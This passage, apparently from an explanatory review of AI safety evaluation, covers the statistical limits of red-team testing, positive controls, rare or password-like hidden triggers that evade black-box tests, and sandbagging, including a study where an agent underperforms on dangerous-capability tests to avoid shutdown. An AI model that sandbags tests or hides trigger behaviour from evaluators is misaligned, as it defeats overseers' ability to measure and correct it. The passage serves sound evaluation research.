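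Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the testers count minor lapses that almost any model would make. The failure rates are then 10% and 15%, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. Even five failures cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6, which is less than one failure does in the campaign with success rates of 90% and 10%. If developers report only the 90%, readers can't tell which of the two campaigns they ran.

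An adaptive campaign, in which a tester bases each prompt on the previous answers, counts as one trial even if it contains 100 prompts, because the prompts are not independent. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different tester or random seed, without using anything learned in the first campaign.

The detection rate measured on the control has a margin of error too. If the procedure finds the capability in 18 of 20 runs on the reference model, the estimated rate is 90%, but the exact 95% lower limit is 72%. If the detection rate is 10% for acceptable models, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the capability is present by a factor of about 9 at the 90% estimate, but only about 3 at the lower limit. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the detection rates they measure on them.

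A good detection rate on the reference model may not carry over to the model under test. Developers may have trained the reference model to show the capability readily, while the model under test needs more skilful prompting. Better methods may also appear after the test. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that new scaffolding could make a released model dangerous, so a developer who argues from inability must show a large margin of safety. It gives the example of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. UK AISI likewise considers such arguments good for systems with low enough capabilities, but less convincing as test results approach the danger threshold.

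### Rare triggers

So far we have assumed that the system has the same success rate in testing and in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies systems that behave differently on a small set of inputs, called triggers, which are rare in tests but may be common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in tests but may encounter it almost every day if its owner lives in a snowy region.

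If 0.1% of test drives are in snow, the evaluator needs about 2,996 drives for a 95% chance of meeting snow at least once. With only 100 drives, there is a 90% chance of meeting none. The results are then the same for a car that always fails in snow and for one that never does. An owner who always drives in snow would see a failure rate of 100% with one car and 0% with the other, so any estimate must be at least 50 points off for one of them. Srivastava proves that the average error for at least one of two such systems is at least

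¼ × (difference in failure rates in use) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the share of triggers among the test inputs and m is the number of tests. For the two cars and 100 drives, this is 23 percentage points.

An evaluator who thinks of snow can simply test the car in snow, but hidden triggers are harder to find. Srivastava shows that if the trigger set is effectively random, choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, and the chance of finding a trigger in m queries is at most mε. Someone could also build a model whose trigger works like a cryptographic password. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs, and can't run the function that checks the password, would have almost no chance of finding the trigger with any feasible number of queries. Srivastava concludes that safety claims about such models need other support, such as inspecting the model's internals or monitoring it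 after release.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a similar limit for claims about every possible input. If a model misbehaves only on one short block of inputs in an unknown place, and the evaluator's queries all miss that block, it looks the same as a model that behaves safely on all inputs. There are about 1.07 billion possible inputs of 30 binary digits, and 1.3 million queries cannot reliably distinguish a model with no bad inputs from one with 201.

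By the rule of three, 1.3 million clean trials on random inputs put the upper limit on the rate at about 0.00023%, and 201 bad inputs fall below that limit, at about 0.00002% of the total. A finite test can therefore support the claim that a behavior is rare on random inputs, but not that it never happens. An attacker who finds one of the 201 inputs can use it repeatedly. This limitation applies when the evaluator knows nothing about the model. Wu and colleagues describe a restricted class of functions in which any incorrect function fails on half of all inputs, so random tests find the fault quickly.

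### Tasks unlike those tested

When a system fails every trial, the result limits its success rate only on tasks like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success on a test shows the least a system can do, and that its performance on real tasks may be much higher because those tasks do not come from the test set.

Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests, which shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble requests from real attackers, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with. Without an assumption that connects the test to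 actual use, a test that finds no harm puts no upper bound on the rate of harm in use.

Wu and colleagues analyse the case where the evaluator knows every setting in which people will use the system. If the settings have no tasks in common, the number of trials needed to measure every success rate grows in proportion to the number of settings. If a single set of test tasks covers all the settings well, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. The evaluator draws tasks from this shared set and, for each setting, gives more weight to the tasks that are more common there.

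Overlap between user groups' tasks also reduces the number of trials needed to conclude that a capability is absent. Suppose that ten groups each draw their tasks evenly from a different half of one question bank. If the system succeeded on 1% of any group's tasks, its success rate across the whole bank would be at least 0.5%. So 598 trials from the whole bank, all of them failures, rule out a 1% rate for all ten groups at once. If the groups had no tasks in common, each would need its own 299 trials, for a total of 2,990.

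### Deliberate underperformance

A system that detects a test may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The trials then underestimate the success rate it can achieve. A positive control can't correct for this if the reference model doesn't underperform in the same way.

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, asked whether test scores alone can separate a system that is holding back from one that is incapable. They studied a simulated agent that takes up to 50 tests of dangerous capability. In each test, it chooses one of five actions and gets a score from 0 to 90, where more dangerous results score higher. The average score ranges from 2.4 for the weakest action to 78.4 for the strongest. The agent is designed to seek high scores, but the evaluator shuts it down if its total reaches a safety threshold.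 If it stays below the threshold, it can act freely for a further period. Dyer and colleagues calculated the agent's best strategy and found that it usually involved giving up points in the tests to reach that period.

One test for sandbagging uses a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the observed scores for an incapable agent by their probability for an agent that follows the best strategy for holding back. In this model, an incapable agent always chooses the weakest action and scores zero 95% of the time. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test can separate these two hypotheses better.

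In 10,000 simulated runs for each hypothesis, the test worked almost perfectly when the safety threshold was 500 points, which allows up to five of the most dangerous results. It was almost useless when the threshold was 100 points, which allows only one, and the free period was 100 steps. Under a strict threshold, an agent that wants to survive has little choice but to act as if it were incapable. If it chooses the same actions as an incapable agent, their scores have the same distribution, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many tests the evaluator runs.

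Dyer and colleagues suggest hiding from the agent how strict the threshold is and how long it could act freely afterwards. The agent would then hold back less carefully and be easier to catch. But the calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the score distribution of every action, what the agent believes about the threshold and the free period, and exactly how an incapable agent would behave. It also assumes that the agent follows the best strategy for the simulated problem. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that knew about the test could choose a strategy that avoids detection.

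In their 2025 auditing study, Taylor and colleagues also found that scores alone were not enough to identify models that sandbag, or underperform on purpose. An evaluator who reports that a capability is absent therefore needs separate evidence that the system was trying. In its template for supporting such claims, UK AISI asks for an explanation of why the evaluation is sufficient, such as evidence that the evaluators followed best practice against sandbagging and against weak prompting or tools.
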